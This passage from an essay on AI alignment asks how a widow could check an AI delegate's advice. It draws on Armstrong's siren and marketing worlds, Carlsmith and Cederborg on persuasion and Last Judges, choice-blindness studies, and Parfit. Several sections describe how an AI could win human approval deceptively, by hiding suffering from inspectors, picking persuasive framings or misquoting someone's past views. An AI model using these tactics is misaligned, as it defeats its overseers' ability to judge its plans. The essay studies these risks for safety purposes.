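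The delegate has the least opportunity to influence the original person if she can only veto its answer, without hearing the reasons. But without reasons, "invest everything for a hundred years" sounds like madness or greed. With an explanation, she can at least find out which of her objections the delegate has considered. Yudkowsky, who would let Fred's protest settle the matter between people, was wary of letting an AI argue its case at all. He guessed that people would be worse off if the system debated with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophy.

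Approval in stages keeps each explanation short, but has the same weakness as the step audit, since murder-Gandhi approved every pill.

A trial can provide information that no explanation can, but it suits some plans better than others. Suppose the widow invests her £10 million for five years before deciding. At 3% a year it grows to about £11.6 million. If the cost of saving a life rises steadily towards the delegate's forecast, she could then save about 2,160 people, slightly more than today. By her own arithmetic she would have lost nothing, but people whom the charity would have saved in the meantime would have died. She can't test giving the money away, because she couldn't get it back. If she always prefers the option she can reverse, she'll keep following the advice to invest, whether or not it is good. Five years also won't show whether a fund can last a century, let alone how much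 future people matter.

The trial could also change her, as a year in the delegate's garden could have changed the birdwatcher. To guard against this, she could have a copy of herself from before the trial read the accounts and decide, if the copy can still reverse the plan. There may not be time for this with a powerful AI. In an old discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, one participant compared human feedback on such a system to letting a passenger grab the steering wheel at 250 miles an hour.

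### Worlds that inspectors cannot resist

People can also approve a bad outcome because it was selected to win their approval. Armstrong imagined an evil AI so strictly controlled that it could only design possible future worlds and show them to people, who would choose whether to create one. It had to be honest about everything else. Its best opportunity to do harm would be a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering where they never look. The AI could hide this suffering because a whole world is far more complicated than any set of tests people could apply to it.

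Armstrong described how he might fall for such a world himself. At first it looks complicated, wrong and frightening, but something about it makes him want to explore. As he does, he seems to understand his own values better, including some he had never put into words. Whenever he has a doubt, he finds something that resolves it and confirms how well the AI knows him. He could spend years there and feel that he was growing wiser the whole time.

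Real moral growth might feel like this. The widow could be shocked by the advice to invest, study it for a month, find an answer to each objection, and come away with a deeper understanding of what she had always cared about. A deceptive delegate would try to produce the same outcome that a faithful one would hope for.

This can happen even if nobody is evil. A search that picks the world people rate highest from an enormous number of possible worlds will tend to find what Armstrong called a *marketing world*, which is extremely good at getting high ratings but may be poor in every other respect. He compared two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a happiness scale. One looks after people who are really happy and leaves them free, while the other controls puppets that look human and can display any emotion. The second will probably score higher, because it can make the puppets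 do whatever the scale rewards.

A commenter objected that a high score doesn't by itself make a world less likely to be good, since a good world could score highly too. Armstrong answered that he wanted a search that would very probably come across an acceptable world and no siren or marketing world, and that the overall proportions were not the issue. He suggested searching less thoroughly, for example by taking the first acceptable world instead of the most attractive one. He also suggested choosing only among the results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions. He considered the resulting 33 million or so possible worlds (2^25) few enough that a marketing world was unlikely to be among them, unless one of the decisions was to turn on an AI that was itself trying to pass the inspection.

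The widow should therefore ask for the delegate's own conclusion rather than the one she would most like. If it drafts a thousand plans and sends the one she is most likely to approve, her approval shows mainly that it can predict her. She would prefer a delegate that settled on its plan without thinking about her veto. For a related check, Arbital similarly proposes that the designers delete any worry about the check from the simulated people's minds. Otherwise, she should at least wait until after the copying to plan the veto, as with the held-out cases.

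### When the explanation determines the reply

Even a delegate with a fixed conclusion has to choose how to explain it. It can tell the widow that the plan breaks her promise to the charity, or that it would let her money save lives long after the charity has closed. Both descriptions could be true, and the delegate may know her well enough to predict that she would agree only if it gave the second.

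Carlsmith thinks highly capable AI systems will face this problem constantly. He expects them to soon be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. People have only a rough understanding of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing obviously does, but it is often unclear whether emotional rhetoric does. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating someone can't always ask that person for guidance, because the situation may be too complicated for a human to understand or there may be too little time. Asking can also be part of the problem, because the AI may know how the person's answer would change with the wording of the question.

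Refusing to answer doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give an advanced AI, described a case in the discussion under *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)*. Bob asks an AI a factual question, and the AI can predict that a straightforward answer would transform his whole morality. A slightly vaguer answer would change it less, but in a completely different direction, and an honest refusal to answer would throw him into a crisis. Each option affects what Bob will come to value, and he hasn't said which effect he would prefer.

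A delegate that chooses how to present its case could make the widow's approval almost useless as evidence. Suppose that, as before, she approves 60% of good conclusions and 50% of bad ones, but the delegate now has five ways to present each conclusion. If her reactions to them are independent and it can predict each one, it can find a presentation that wins her approval for 99% of good conclusions and 97% of bad ones. Her approval then raises her confidence that a conclusion is good from 70% to only about 70.4%. A faithful delegate that is convinced it's right might choose its words just as carefully, so she can't tell from the skill of the presentation whether her delegate is faithful.

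She can reduce this influence by having someone other than the delegate write the explanation. She could also give ten fresh copies of herself different versions of the explanation. If only five approve, the difference is probably due to the presentation. But a bad argument that is convincing in every version would still persuade all ten.

She can also test herself as a judge. She writes down 20 conclusions she is certain are wrong, and skilled advocates argue for each as well as they can. If she approves six, her false approval rate is about 30%, assuming she was right to reject them at the start. If she has a 60% chance of approving a good conclusion, approving the delegate's answer would raise her confidence in it from 70% to about 82%. Even 82% may be too high, because the delegate knows her better than any advocate she could hire.

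### People who defend answers they did not give

Research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, suggests that the widow's ability to give clear reasons for her approval is weak evidence that it is reliable, though it might make her trust it more.

Johansson and colleagues did the first such experiment in 2005. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of these switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected even after the experiment. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.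 *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* interprets such answers as made-up explanations for a choice the person never made.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey about general moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then used another magic trick to reverse some answers, and asked participants about the views they now appeared to hold. Most reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had answered moments before.

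So even if the widow reads the plan, agrees to it and explains why with great conviction, she may have made up the explanation afterwards. The experiments also suggest that the delegate could mislead her by misquoting her. If its report begins, "As you said last spring, it makes no difference when a person lives," when she said the opposite, she may not notice, and may go on to defend the view as her own. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a related technique in stage magic called *forcing*, in which the performer steers a spectator towards a particular option and the spectator reports having chosen freely.

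She should therefore check any such claim against her own written records, including her verdicts on the held-out cases. The experiments don't show that people will accept every reversal. Someone who ticks a box about a public controversy may have no firm opinion on it, but the widow has cared about her promise for years, so a stranger would probably find it much harder to persuade her that she never made it.

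### Why a judge cannot replace a good goal

Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023) that a team shouldn't worry less about which goal it gives an AI just because a Last Judge can stop a bad one. This off switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal is right. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping their AI, they thought it was broken, and a rival was about to launch something terrible.

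His main argument concerns a judge who is also an extrapolated person, such as a wiser version of someone called Steve. Arbital describes a check of this type, in which the AI would first work out what everyone would want, and the result would then be accepted or rejected based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. In the terms used for the widow, such a judge is a second delegate, and somebody would have to check it for drift too.

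Cederborg shows how the second delegate could fail even if the switch works perfectly. Suppose the designers misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is, so their procedure extrapolates something that resembles Steve but isn't him. The result is clever enough to realise this and feels that, having never been human, it has no right to interfere with a human project, so it approves a disastrous plan. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't see what is wrong with the plan, and the AI doesn't detect a mistake because it is pursuing the goal it has.

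The designers could require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg thinks this might make matters worse. A hypothetical mind called Dave approves of any procedure that produces Dave, so the requirement favours minds like his. A properly extrapolated Steve might reject a procedure because it favours Daves. The requirement would then exclude that version of Steve, and a Dave could end up representing Steve instead. Similarly, if the judge and the AI's goal depend on the same hidden mistake, a judge who understood the mistake would disapprove of its own origin, so the requirement would remove the judge who could have warned about it.

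These examples are contrived, and a judge is unlikely to fail in exactly these ways, but the point about shared mistakes applies to the widow. If the copying process lost her feeling of gratitude, her delegate and any judge made from another copy would both see nothing wrong with leaving the nurse out, but the living widow would notice. Cederborg doubts that any ordinary human understands extrapolation well enough for their approval of a procedure to mean much. That is a good reason not to ask the widow whether the simulation works, but she can object to what happens to the nurse without understanding the simulation.

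Cederborg doesn't oppose having a Last Judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes every crash harmless. Brakes can even do harm if they help the driver arrive safely somewhere worse than a crash. In the same way, a judge who stops every faulty version of an AI might help a team build one that does precisely the wrong thing. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, he adds that people could attach a Last Judge to an AI with almost any goal, so having one doesn't help them choose the goal.

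Several people replied under *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)* to Cederborg's broader argument that more researchers should look for flaws in proposed goals. One preferred to aim for *corrigible* AI systems, which accept correction from people, and doubted that governments or armies would irreversibly hand over power to an AI. Another would extrapolate only one person or a small group, chosen because they want everybody's values satisfied. A third thought that nobody should build an AI that rules by its own values, and that people should keep powerful systems in secure research laboratories. Cederborg answered that his work would still be useful if somebody went ahead anyway, because finding a flaw might persuade that team to stop. The first and third replies avoid giving any AI a final goal that people can't change, and the second requires choosing the right people at the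 start, so none of them depends on a Last Judge catching a bad goal at the end.

### Whether earlier values keep their authority

Giving the widow a veto assumes that her present values should overrule those of a delegate that started out as her. In ordinary life, the later self usually decides. The woman who reversed her politics votes at fifty-five according to her current views, not those she held at twenty-five. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered someone who for years wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does. It seems odd to say that the old desire still gives this person a reason to write poems.

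Parfit also described a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. She may well feel that she owes it to the young man she married to refuse, and that the older man can't release her from the promise.

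The poet's old desire seems to have no authority, while the young nobleman's ideals seem to have some. One difference is that the nobleman foresaw the change and rejected it in advance. But this can't be enough by itself, because a young fanatic could make the same arrangement to bind a wiser older self, and most people would hope his wife broke her promise. It also matters why the nobleman changed. If he has learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, his younger self might have wanted his wife to listen. If he has just grown used to being rich, that is the change he asked her to guard against.

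The widow has a stronger claim than either man's younger self, because she is still alive. The delegate isn't a later version of her, and she kept her right to decide when she asked it for advice. She can refuse its plan for her own money without believing that her values are better than the delegate's. Her claim is weaker where the plan affects other people. If a Last Judge from 1800 could have stopped the future, the freed slaves' descendants would have had good reason to complain that the judge's values counted instead of theirs.

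Before the delegate starts, she can write down which causes of a change in views she would accept, perhaps new facts and arguments but not loneliness or boredom. This leaves more room for growth than judging the conclusion by her present opinions, and it gives her something to compare with her later reaction. After a month of explanations, she will have changed somewhat. If she then approves a plan that breaks the list's rules, she has to decide whether to follow the list or her new opinion, and the delegate has influenced only the opinion.

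She could leave that decision to her executor, as the nobleman left his to his wife. His wife had lived with him and could see whether he had learned something about the peasants or grown fond of his estate. The executor hasn't lived through the delegate's thousand years, and can judge what changed it only from the record it kept and any reruns the widow paid for.
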